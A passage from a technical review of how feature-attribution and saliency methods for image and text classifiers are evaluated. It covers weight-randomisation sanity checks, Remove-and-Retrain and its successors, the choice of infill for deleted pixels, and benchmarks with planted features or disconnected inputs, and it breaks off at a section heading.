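These experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. The evidence is a set of example maps, but the differences Yona and Greenfeld describe are large, and the tasks determine which part of the image is relevant. The experiments don't refute the narrower claim about later layers, because they compare networks with different training, and a network that has learned to find shapes could already suppress the digit in its early layers. Yona and Greenfeld did not compare the maps for two classes from a single network trained on both, a test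 that guided backpropagation had failed before.

Adebayo and colleagues had themselves noted that a network's architecture alone, with random weights, can produce useful representations of an image. A user might therefore still learn something about the architecture from a map that ignores the weights. They thought such a map was suitable only where knowing about the architecture would be enough.

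### Noise passes, and faithful maps can partly fail

Binder and colleagues compared the randomisation test with a deletion test on a thousand ImageNet photographs and found that the two tests ranked the attribution methods in nearly opposite orders. Guided backpropagation again did poorly when they randomised the weights. For the deletion test, they blurred the 30 patches of each image that a method scored highest. The classifier's score fell much more when the patches came from guided backpropagation or several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation than when they came from the gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

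They traced part of the disagreement to the measure of similarity. For a patch of two maps A and B, the SSIM is

SSIM = [(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean of the scores in the patch, σ² is the variance of the scores, σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the scores in the two maps are unrelated, σ_AB is about zero, so the second fraction and the SSIM are both close to zero. A random number generator that drew a new map each time would therefore get an almost perfect result, even though its maps would contain no information about the model.

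Binder and colleagues concluded that the test can't separate a method's response to the weights from how noisy its maps are. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues is consistent with this, since random noise had almost no similarity to anything it was compared with. The gradient of a deep ReLU network also statistically resembles noise, so its low similarity after randomisation may come partly from that noise.

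They also object that cascading randomisation begins at the top and leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the lake can't affect the output, whether the layers above are trained or random. A faithful map shouldn't highlight the lake in either case, so the two maps will look similar. When they randomised only the layers of VGG-16 above the twelfth, layer-wise relevance propagation still highlighted a golf ball, its hole and the flagstick, but not the grass.

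Strong activations also tend to stay important when the weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues considered a neuron that gives random weights to two sets with the same number of activations. They proved that if the activations in one set are at least K times as large as those in the other, the weaker set rarely contributes more than the stronger one. For K = 10, their formula gives a probability of about 3%.

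Skip connections have a similar effect. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the random weights. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, the scores for the thousand classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The map barely changed, but because the network's behaviour had barely changed either, a test that required a completely different map would have penalised a correct description.

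Several of these researchers had invented layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that does badly on the randomisation test. That doesn't affect their mathematics, but their deletion test deserves some caution. Blurring removes edges and texture but hardly alters smooth areas, so a method that draws edges may choose patches where blurring does damage, whatever class it is explaining. Binder and colleagues acknowledged that the deletion test is imperfect, because it creates implausible images just as randomisation creates implausible models. Their argument about lower layers applies only while some layers keep their trained weights, so it doesn't explain how a method can produce a clear picture from a fully randomised network, as Nie and colleagues had predicted for guided backpropagation.

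Binder and colleagues don't dispute that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. They would use the test only to check whether randomisation changes a map at all, and would not rank the methods that pass by how much their maps change.

On that reading, the finding that guided backpropagation neglects the later layers still holds. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still use guided backpropagation as their example of a method that fails the sanity checks. Integrated Gradients fails only when the signs of its scores are ignored. Passing shows only that a method responds to the model. For the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, a method could produce a different map after every change to the weights and still never highlight the snow.

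Researchers kept using the test. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, called it highly recognised in the field. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied cascading randomisation to a newer kind of image classifier. It reported the rank correlation without signs, the version that had made Integrated Gradients appear to fail.

### Random networks as a control for other methods

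In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with standard methods. The analysis found parts of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some points passed by chance.

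*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that the same problem affects neural network research well beyond saliency maps. For example, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property such as sentiment from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, they may conclude that the network represents sentiment. The paper reports this analysis on 300 sentences from film reviews, using a version of the language model BERT with completely random weights. The probe still predicted sentiment with some accuracy. Many of the activations also had statistically significant correlations with sentiment, before correction for the number of tests.

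Correcting for multiple tests would remove those correlations, as it would for the salmon. The correction doesn't help when a result is well above chance but no better than a random network would give. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on the trained network and on randomised copies of it, with the copies as the null hypothesis. If a probe were right 75% of the time on the trained network and 70% on random ones, only the five-point difference could count as evidence that the network had learned something.

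This test is stricter than the original sanity check, because a map or a probe result can change after randomisation without getting worse. The new test checks whether the trained network gives a better result than the randomised copies, by whatever standard the researcher has chosen. It can also take little compute. With B random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. For probes, the test eliminated some false discoveries and considerably reduced the remaining effects.

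A fully random network is only one possible control. Randomising a single block of layers tests whether a result depends on what that block learned, and a partly trained network can show whether the result appears early in training. The paper still treats beating these controls as a weak test, because several incompatible explanations may fit the trained network equally well and all do better than chance.

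## From 2018: deleting pixels and retraining the model

Unlike the randomisation test, the deletion test addresses whether a map highlights the right pixels, but its altered images may be out of distribution. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) dealt with this by training new classifiers on the altered images, a procedure they called Remove and Retrain (ROAR).

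### How Remove and Retrain works

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace a set fraction of the pixels, highest scores first, with the data set's average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other fractions, and do the same with pixels chosen at random.

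An attribution method does well if accuracy falls further than it does with random removal.

The new classifier is trained entirely on images with blanked-out pixels, so images with missing pixels no longer differ from its training data. If it still performs badly, the missing pixels probably contained information that the rest of the image lacks.

Hooker and colleagues measured how much difference retraining makes by blanking out a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. The original classifier's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%, but classifiers trained on the altered photographs reached 63.5% on average. This suggests that only about 13 of the 76 points lost in the ordinary deletion test came from missing information. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so a random tenth of a photograph still shows most of what is in it.

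### Common methods that did worse than random removal

The team used ResNet-50 networks and three collections of photographs: ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images, Food-101, with 75,750 images of dishes, and Birdsnap, with 47,386 images of birds. They removed 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels and trained five networks for each combination of method, fraction and collection. They also ran a reversed version that kept the highest-scoring pixels and blanked the rest. The two versions together required 540 altered data sets and 2,700 training runs.

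The table gives the average accuracy after removing the 90% of pixels that each method ranked highest. SmoothGrad, squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad are ways of averaging several maps, which here are gradient maps.

| Ranking | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7% | 84.5% |
| Random | 38.1% | 68.4% |
| Edge detector | 44.3% | 69.6% |
| Gradient | 56.1% | 78.4% |
| Integrated Gradients | 60.3% | 80.9% |
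| Guided backpropagation | 59.8% | 75.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0% | 83.1% |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| VarGrad | 9.2% | 15.7% |

Lower accuracy is better, so the gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal, and worse than an edge detector that ignores the classifier. The result was the same on ImageNet, where accuracy was 66.8% with the gradient, 68.2% with Integrated Gradients and 70.4% with guided backpropagation, against 63.5% with random removal. Hooker and colleagues describe the three as consistently worse than random, but there were small exceptions. When they removed only 10% of the pixels on Birdsnap, accuracy was 58.5% with guided backpropagation and 60.1% with random removal.

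Other teams got similar results for Integrated Gradients on the small CIFAR-10 images. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) reports that the method scored poorly despite satisfying completeness and Sensitivity, while Grad-CAM did well. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), deleting pixels in the order ranked by Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation or DeepSHAP (a combination of DeepLIFT and SHAP) didn't lower accuracy until 70% of the pixels were gone.

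### Averaging maps, and what happens to the signs

SmoothGrad makes several copies of an image, adds random noise to each, computes a map for each copy and averages the maps. Squared SmoothGrad squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores instead of the average. Hooker and colleagues used 15 noisy copies. The squared version was the default in the code released with the original SmoothGrad paper, although the paper didn't describe it.

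Suppose four noisy copies give these gradients for two pixels:

| Pixel | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Squared SmoothGrad | VarGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, −5, 5, −5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

SmoothGrad ranks B first because A's gradients cancel out when averaged. The other two methods rank A first because the output is very sensitive to it, whether the effect is positive or negative. Those two usually give similar maps because the average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average. When the average gradient is small, as it was for many of the images, its square adds little.

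Removing 90% of the pixels from ImageNet images lowered the retrained model's accuracy to 11.1% with squared SmoothGrad and 10.4% with VarGrad. Squaring a single map, without averaging, made each of the three basic methods slightly better than random removal. Squaring ranks pixels by the size of their scores, so a large negative score counts as much as a large positive one.

The reversed test also suggests that the signs of the scores were a large part of the problem. On Food-101, accuracy was 78.8% when the team kept only the tenth of the pixels that the gradient ranked highest, and 78.4% when they kept only the lowest tenth. The lowest-ranked pixels have the most negative scores, and they were evidently about as useful to a new classifier as the highest-ranked ones. With squared SmoothGrad, accuracy was 73.1% for the highest tenth and 8.3% for the lowest.

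When a signed map does worse than random, the result may be due more to the order of removal than to the map. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves the strongest negative evidence in the image until the end.

The methods also ranked differently in the reversed test. On Food-101, a classifier given only the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels was most accurate with SmoothGrad, at 83.3%, and less accurate with squared SmoothGrad than with the plain gradient. Hooker and colleagues considered this version poor at distinguishing methods, since most of the accuracies were close together.

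### The retrained network is a different network

An attribution describes the original classifier, but ROAR measures the accuracy of retrained models. Srinivas and Fleuret objected that retraining can make a network use parts of the input that the original had ignored. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of a data set, more than how well it explains a particular model.

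Retraining can cause a faithful map to get a poor score. If an experimenter blanked out the snow in the training images of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, and then retrained, the new classifier could learn to recognise the animals instead. Accuracy would stay high, so a map that had correctly highlighted the snow would score poorly.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledged that the two networks differ. They argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. That's plausible when both networks have the same architecture and learn from the same photographs, but their own demonstration on artificial data shows how the two can come apart. Each example had 16 features,

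x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

where z, η and ε are random and the label is 1 when z is positive. Only four entries of the vector a are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the label. The team removed the other twelve first, the worst possible order. A linear model that they didn't retrain lost accuracy quickly, while a retrained one lost none until all twelve uninformative features were gone. They took this as evidence that retraining gives the right verdict.

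This conclusion is correct about the data. But every feature also contains some of the same noise, η, and a linear model can use an uninformative feature to subtract that noise from an informative one. The original model therefore probably relied on some of the twelve features. If so, the ordinary deletion test correctly measured a loss when they were removed, and an attribution that gave them credit would have been faithful.

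### Two copies of the same feature

Redundant features can keep the retraining test from showing that an attribution is correct, even when the retrained model behaves much like the original. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both always equal the label, which is 0 or 1 equally often, and x₃ is an unrelated coin flip. The model uses only x₁, so a correct attribution gives x₁ a score of 1 and the others 0. The experimenter removes x₁ first, then x₂ or x₃ at random because their scores are tied.

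| Accuracy after removing | One feature | Two features |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attribution, original model | 50% | 50% |
| Correct attribution, ROAR | 100% | 75% |
| Random order, ROAR | 100% | 83% |
| Correct attribution, new scores after each retraining | 100% | 50% |

After x₁ is removed, a retrained model uses x₂ instead. At that stage, ROAR gives the same result for the correct attribution, a random order, and a wrong attribution that points to x₃. The results differ only at the next step, and the difference is small.

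Hooker and colleagues knew about this problem. They hoped to detect redundancy by removing several fractions of the pixels and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. They also mentioned computing new scores after every retraining, but thought this was unnecessary for deep networks and would take too much computation at their scale.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, applied that idea to text and called it Recursive ROAR. They mask the highest-scoring tenth of the words, retrain the model, compute new scores with the retrained model, and repeat. In "The movie is great. I really liked it.", the original model may rely only on "great". Once "great" is masked, a retrained model can rely on "liked", and a faithful method should then give "liked" a high score. In the table above, the same procedure finds x₂ at the second step.

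The weights of a linear model served as the attribution on the artificial data with 16 features. Recursive ROAR gave the same curve as the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On a set of long medical records about diabetes, which contain many redundancies, the gradient beat random masking only when the scores were recomputed.

Their main experiment covered eight text data sets and two kinds of network, with five training runs each. They scored each method by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the largest area possible, so zero means no better than random. With RoBERTa, a language model, Integrated Gradients scored 57% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, slightly ahead of the gradient at 51%. On the hardest of three sets of artificial reading questions, Integrated Gradients scored −28% and the gradient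 34%, though both figures were very uncertain. No method was best in every case, and Integrated Gradients often didn't do well enough to justify using about 50 times as much computation as the gradient.

Recursion deals with redundancy, but each step trains a new model. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test can therefore evaluate a method only for an architecture and a task, not for a particular trained network.

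*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the retraining. It fine-tunes a language model once on text with masked words, so that masked text is no longer out of distribution. The tester can then mask words and recompute scores on the same model, checking at each step that the masked text still resembles its training data. This tests the network that someone would use, provided they are willing to use the fine-tuned model.

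### The shape of the deleted region

In the first table, keeping only the tenth of the pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest gave an accuracy of 83.1% on Food-101, almost as high as using the whole photograph. Keeping a random tenth gave 68.4%. The 83.1% is hard to explain by the information left in the pixels alone.

*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) showed that the pattern of blanked-out pixels can itself reveal the class. For example, a classifier might decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution method highlights the object, so the experimenter blanks out the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. A retrained classifier can then tell the class from which side is blank, so its accuracy stays high and the attribution method gets a bad score despite having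 highlighted the right pixels.

To find out how much this matters, they trained a network on the patterns alone, with no pixel values, for eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy reached almost 80%, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They described the effect in terms of mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M is the pattern of removed pixels (the mask) and x′ is the altered image, then

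I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, which is what the test ought to measure. The second is the information in the mask alone. The last is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known. If every missing pixel has the same fixed colour, anyone can read the mask off the image, so the last term is zero and doesn't offset the second.

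Their remedy is to make the mask hard to see. They replace each missing pixel by a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x(i, j) = ⅙ · (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + ¹⁄₁₂ · (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the four direct neighbours have values of 6, 6, 12 and 12, and the four diagonal neighbours have the same values, the missing pixel gets the value 36/6 + 36/12 = 9. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, their equations depend on each other, so a computer solves them together. Adding a little random noise keeps a network from learning to recognise the averages.

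They called this infill noisy linear imputation. The infilled images looked natural enough that retraining the model made little difference to the ranking of the eight methods, so they dropped the retraining and named the resulting test Remove and Debias, or ROAD. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear infill |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first against lowest first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
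| Highest scores first against lowest first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, highest first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, lowest first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

The new infill also changed how the methods ranked. When Rong and colleagues filled in removed pixels with a fixed colour, SmoothGrad ranked worst among the versions of Integrated Gradients if they removed the highest-scoring pixels first, and best if they removed the lowest-scoring first. With the noisy linear infill it ranked best in both orders, followed by plain Integrated Gradients, the squared version and VarGrad. So the large advantage of squaring and variance that Hooker's team had found didn't appear on CIFAR-10. Even with a fixed colour and retraining, plain Integrated Gradients ranked above the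 squared version and VarGrad when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first.

Agreement between the two orders of removal supports the ranking but doesn't prove it correct, because both could share the same bias. Rong and colleagues also point out that some disagreement may be legitimate, since one method might be better at finding important pixels and another at finding unimportant ones.

### Blurred maps get better scores

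Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found a bias of that kind related to the shape of the mask. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, they compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One blanked out scattered pixels, and the other blanked out a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither used any information about the classifier.

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
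|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Hooker's team compared every method with deleting scattered random pixels. They noticed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels all over the image. A classifier can guess a missing pixel from the ones around it, but not a whole missing bird, so part of these two methods' large advantage may have come from removing connected areas. Deleting a random rectangle from each image would also score very well on this test, so it would have been a harder control to beat.

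Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps, which makes high scores clump together. With a Gaussian blur, accuracy fell further, which counts as a better result, in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model, and they concluded that a better score isn't by itself evidence of a more informative map. Among the unblurred maps, smoother ones also tended to get better ROAR scores, with smoothness explaining between 82% and 95% of the variation between methods.

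*Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* contains an earlier sign of this. Its method scored slightly below Grad-CAM, which makes smooth maps, but matched Grad-CAM's score when its own maps were smoothed.

Blurring a noisy map might improve it even though blurring discards information, just as the average of ten readings from an imprecise thermometer is usually closer to the true temperature than any single reading. This could explain the result of the blurring experiment, but not the result for the random rectangles, which contained nothing to improve. Song and colleagues recommend reporting how smooth each method's maps are next to its ROAR score, which would at least let readers see when the two rankings coincide.

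### The infill can decide the ranking

Many researchers still run deletion tests without retraining, so they must choose what replaces the deleted pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, tested how much that choice matters. They used the deletion test to rank more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and repeated the ranking with different infills. The 11 infills included black, average colours, random noise, local averages, shuffled pixels and versions that preserved some of the image's frequencies. The ranking changed greatly from one infill to another, both for the ResNet-50 and for a vision transformer, a newer kind of image classifier.

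They proved that the problem exists even for a linear model. If the infill is zero, the best possible methods for the deletion test are gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE, which scores pixels by hiding random parts of the image. If the infill adds uniform random noise to each feature, the best possible methods are the gradient and SmoothGrad.

The bond and start-up example shows why. Setting the bond to zero changes the prediction by $105,000, and setting the start-up to zero changes it by $10,000. Adding a random amount between $0 and $1 changes the prediction by about 53 cents on average for the bond and $5 for the start-up. The choice of infill determines whether the test measures the effect of removing an input or of changing it slightly, and each group of methods estimates one of these effects.

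The insertion test, which restores pixels to a fully infilled image, gave much more stable rankings. But Picard and colleagues measured each image's distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal activations, and found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images far out of distribution. Most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. The researchers suspect that insertion mostly favours methods that quickly make the image look normal again.

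None of the existing infills both removed information and kept the image in distribution. The infills that lowered the class scores most effectively also produced the strangest images. Using a generative model to fill the gap realistically causes a different problem. For example, if a classifier recognises huskies by snow and the test removes the snow, the generative model paints more snow based on the rest of the picture. The classifier's score stays high, so a map that correctly highlighted the snow appears to be wrong.

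They propose making a separate infill for each model. Using only the model, an optimiser searches for an image that brings the activations feeding the final layer as close to zero as possible, while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of natural photographs. The tester then takes replacement pixels from this image. Because the image doesn't depend on the photograph, it can't put the snow back. In their measurements, this infill offered a better compromise between removing information and staying in distribution than the others.

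Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best image. Also, even if the complete image is uninformative to the model, pasting a piece of it into a photograph creates new edges and combinations that the optimisation did not account for.

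## From 2019: benchmarks in which the right answer is known

In a deletion test, researchers damage an image and infer from the result what the model relied on. From 2019, several teams instead set up experiments in which they knew the answer before they ran an attribution method. Some planted a feature in the training data that the model had to use to reach its accuracy. Others built the network so that certain inputs could not affect the output, or generated images by computer so that they knew where every object was and could remove its parts cleanly.

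### A watermark that the model has to use

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an attribution method would reveal that a cancer classifier was relying on a watermark on the X-rays. Adding a watermark to every X-ray that shows cancer doesn't ensure that the classifier uses it, because the classifier could look at the tumours instead. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) changed the labels first so that a classifier couldn't rely only on what was already in the images.

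They keep each label with probability r and flip it otherwise. Take 1,000 X-rays, half of them with cancer, and let r be 0.5, so that a coin toss decides every label. Then put a watermark on each image whose new label is positive. On average, this gives:

| | Positive label, watermark | Negative label, no watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 250 | 250 |
| No cancer | 250 | 250 |

A classifier that looks only at tumours will now be right half the time, and one that reads the watermark can be right every time. Any accuracy above 50%, apart from luck, must come from the watermark. In general, a classifier that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most

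p* = max(r, 1 − r)

The limit is 80% when r = 0.8 and 100% when r = 1. At r = 1 the labels are unchanged, so high accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the watermark. Luck has little effect on accuracy in a large test. When r = 0.5, guessing gets at least 60 of 100 images right about 3% of the time, but gets at least 600 of 1,000 right less than once in a billion tries.

Zhou and colleagues then measure the share of the attribution that falls where the watermark can appear, ignoring signs:

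Attr% = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in the region / Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

The region has to cover every place where a watermark might be. If positive images had a watermark at the top and negative images had one at the bottom, a classifier could answer "negative" because the top was empty, and a map that highlighted the empty top would be faithful.

### What five methods did with planted features

Zhou and colleagues used photographs of bird species that a classifier easily confuses, and five kinds of planted feature: a watermark, a blurred edge, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours and a stripe of noisy pixels. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5 and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

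None of the five methods consistently put nearly all its attribution in the right region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% there when the region covered 40% of the image. An evenly spread map would have put 40% there. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. As the networks became more accurate during training, and so relied more on the planted feature, the share of attribution in the right region rose clearly only for SHAP on watermarks. No method got better at finding a feature when it was made less visible, although people most need help with features they can't easily see.

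Requiring a share of nearly 100% is somewhat too strict. Accuracy depends only on which class the classifier picks, while attributions explain the score behind that choice. Suppose the score is 10w + b, where w is +1 with a watermark and −1 without, and b is a number between −2 and 2 that depends on the bird. The watermark makes this classifier always right, but the bird still changes the score, so a faithful map could give the bird up to a sixth of the attribution. Faint noise also lowers the share. If a watermark covers 2% of the image and its pixels score ten times as high as all the others, it gets only 17% of the total, even though it is easy to see on the map. Neither point explains why the same method did well on one planted feature and badly on another.

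Zhou and colleagues also tried values of r between 0.5 and 1, where the bird and the planted feature can both help, and used Shapley values to work out what share of the attribution the feature should get. With r = 0.8 and a perfect classifier, guessing gives 50% accuracy, the bird alone at most 80%, and the planted feature alone 100%. Adding the feature first raises accuracy by 50 points, and adding it after the bird raises it by at least 20. The average is at least 35 of the 50 points gained, so the feature should get at least 70% of the attribution. In general, its share should be at least 1.5 − r. Although SHAP approximates Shapley values, its attributions fell as r rose only for the watermark and showed no such trend for the other planted features.

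The same design works for text. The researchers took beer reviews with random labels and changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A network with attention, which weights each word when the network combines them, then classified more than 97% of the reviews correctly. People often read attention weights as attributions, but the articles got only 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words.

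### Pasted objects

In BAM, the earliest of these benchmarks, the right answer is a comparison rather than a number. In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut out objects from ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each kind of object appeared in each kind of scene, for a total of 100,000 images. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

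Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is about chance, and slightly raised the second network's, from 94.0% to 95.5%. So an attribution method should give a pasted dog more credit when explaining the object network than when explaining the scene network. Yang and Kim made three comparisons:

- Between the two networks, on the same image. Grad-CAM had the largest difference of the methods that score pixels.
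- Between two images, for the scene network. The dog should score lower than the patch of scenery it covers. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient got this right most often.
- Between an image and a copy with a dog that makes no difference. They adjusted the dog's pixels until adding it hardly changed any class score, then checked whether the average attribution in that area changed by more than 10%. For most methods, including Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, it rose by much more in over 80% of the images. Grad-CAM and the gradient were the exceptions.

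The gradient therefore did well on two comparisons but poorly on the one between networks. Yang and Kim concluded that users should choose a method based on which kind of error matters most to them.

A faithful map can fail the test in which the dog makes no difference to the class score, because the effects of the dog's parts may cancel out. The head might raise the score by 5 and the body lower it by 5. A faithful map would then give large scores to both, with opposite signs. Yang and Kim kept only positive scores, so they would have seen only the head highlighted and counted that as an error.

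They also trained scene networks on images of ten types of scene, varying how many of the types included dogs. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten types had dogs, it fell only from 95% to 93%. Grad-CAM's score for the dog fell closely in line with the dog's importance. Guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed and always showed the edges of the dog. In earlier tests, its maps had also hardly changed from one class to another.

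### A model given one cue may use another

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) used the background as the planted feature. The team put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, and trained a network to tell birds from dogs. The network then correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them. The team compared the maps from 15 attribution methods with two answer keys. One put all the attribution on the background, and the other weighted the background by each method's own map of the background without an animal.

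SSIM similarity to the second key ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, and the team concluded that the methods could reveal this fault. But the ranking of the methods depended on the key. VarGrad scored highest on the second key, at 0.98, and almost lowest on the first, at 0.075. Under the first key, the correct attribution is spread evenly across the whole background, but a network that recognises bamboo by a few stems would not produce an even spread.

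Adebayo and colleagues also tested a different fault by flipping 10% of the training labels. For each method, the map for a mislabelled training image closely resembled the map for the same image from a network trained with the right label, with an SSIM of 0.73 to 0.99. They suggested from this that attributions might be no use for finding labelling mistakes. The maps may not have been wrong, though, because both networks may have relied on the same parts of the animal.

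Zhou and colleagues objected to the answer key for the backgrounds. They trained a network on the same data and found it highly accurate on the animals alone and on the backgrounds alone. The 97% accuracy on empty backgrounds shows that the background was enough for the network, but not that the network ignored the animal. A map that highlighted the dog could therefore be faithful but count as wrong under the answer key. Even a map that highlighted only the background might reflect the network's use of the dog's outline, because the hole in the background is dog-shaped.

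Assigning labels at random answers this objection, because the animal then can't help the network predict the label. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, thought that designing the data was still not enough. They trained a network on two images, each with a large shape in the centre and a small one near the edge, and it classified both correctly. It was still right every time when given only the small shapes, but did no better than chance with only the large ones, so it had learned to ignore the large shapes even though the designers had planted both. Two training images are an extreme case, but a network can also reach the same accuracy in several ways on larger data sets.

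Zhang and colleagues include the watermark experiments in this criticism, but it applies to those only in part. Because the labels are random, any accuracy above chance must come from somewhere inside the marked region, though the network may not use all of it. For example, it might use only the letters "IMG" in a watermark and ignore the digits after them. Attr% allows for this because it counts attribution anywhere in the region as correct. A score that required the method to highlight the whole watermark would penalize it for correctly leaving out the digits.

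### Networks with disconnected inputs

Another way to know the right answer is to prevent part of the input from affecting the output. In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) arranged four photographs in a square and passed each one separately through the convolutional layers of a trained classifier. Each photograph then had its own final layer for computing class scores. The score for the top-left photograph could not depend on the other three, so any attribution they received for it was wrong. The bottom-right photograph showed the same class as the top-left one, to catch methods that highlight anything typical of the class.

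The measure is the share of positive attribution that falls in the correct quarter. A map spread evenly over the square scores 25%. The team compared this arrangement with the usual grid test, in which one network sees all four photographs together. In that test, a map for one breed of dog that also highlights a dog of another breed may be faithful, because the second dog can raise the first breed's score.

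In the disconnected network, the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation were almost perfect at the level of pixels. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class. It computes the gradient for each channel of a convolutional layer, averages it over the whole image, and multiplies the channel's activations by this one average. Suppose a channel detects butterflies, and there is a butterfly in the top-left and bottom-right photographs:

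| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient of the top-left score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM (average gradient × activation) | ¼ | 0 | 0 | ¼ |

Averaging the gradient discards its location, so Grad-CAM assigns half of its attribution to a butterfly that could not have affected the score.

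The good results are less informative than this failure. A disconnected pixel has a gradient of exactly zero, so any method that sends the gradient back from the score will pass. Guided backpropagation also passed, although it produces nearly the same image for every class. The test also doesn't measure which pixels within the top-left photograph the method highlights.

On the ordinary grid, the methods ranked differently. At the level of pixels, the gradient and Integrated Gradients placed positive attribution almost as often outside the right photograph as inside it, while Grad-CAM did well. But Grad-CAM normally explains only the layers after the last convolution, which is much easier than explaining the entire network. When Rao and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and gradient times input at the last convolutional layer, both methods did about as well as Grad-CAM.

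Blurring had a similar effect. On VGG19, a heavily blurred Integrated Gradients map of the pixels scored higher than Grad-CAM, as one might expect from Song and colleagues' work on ROAR. Blurring gradient times input helped on VGG19 but not on networks with batch normalisation, a step that centres the values passed between layers. The team suggested that centring scrambles the signs of the contributions, so a local average no longer shows whether an area helped. Adding batch normalisation to VGG19 removed the benefit, which supports this explanation.

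Few real classifiers have four separate final layers, so Rao and colleagues also tested a more natural setup in which information can leak across the borders between photographs. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), an earlier version of this work, reports very similar results to those with complete separation.

### Networks built by hand

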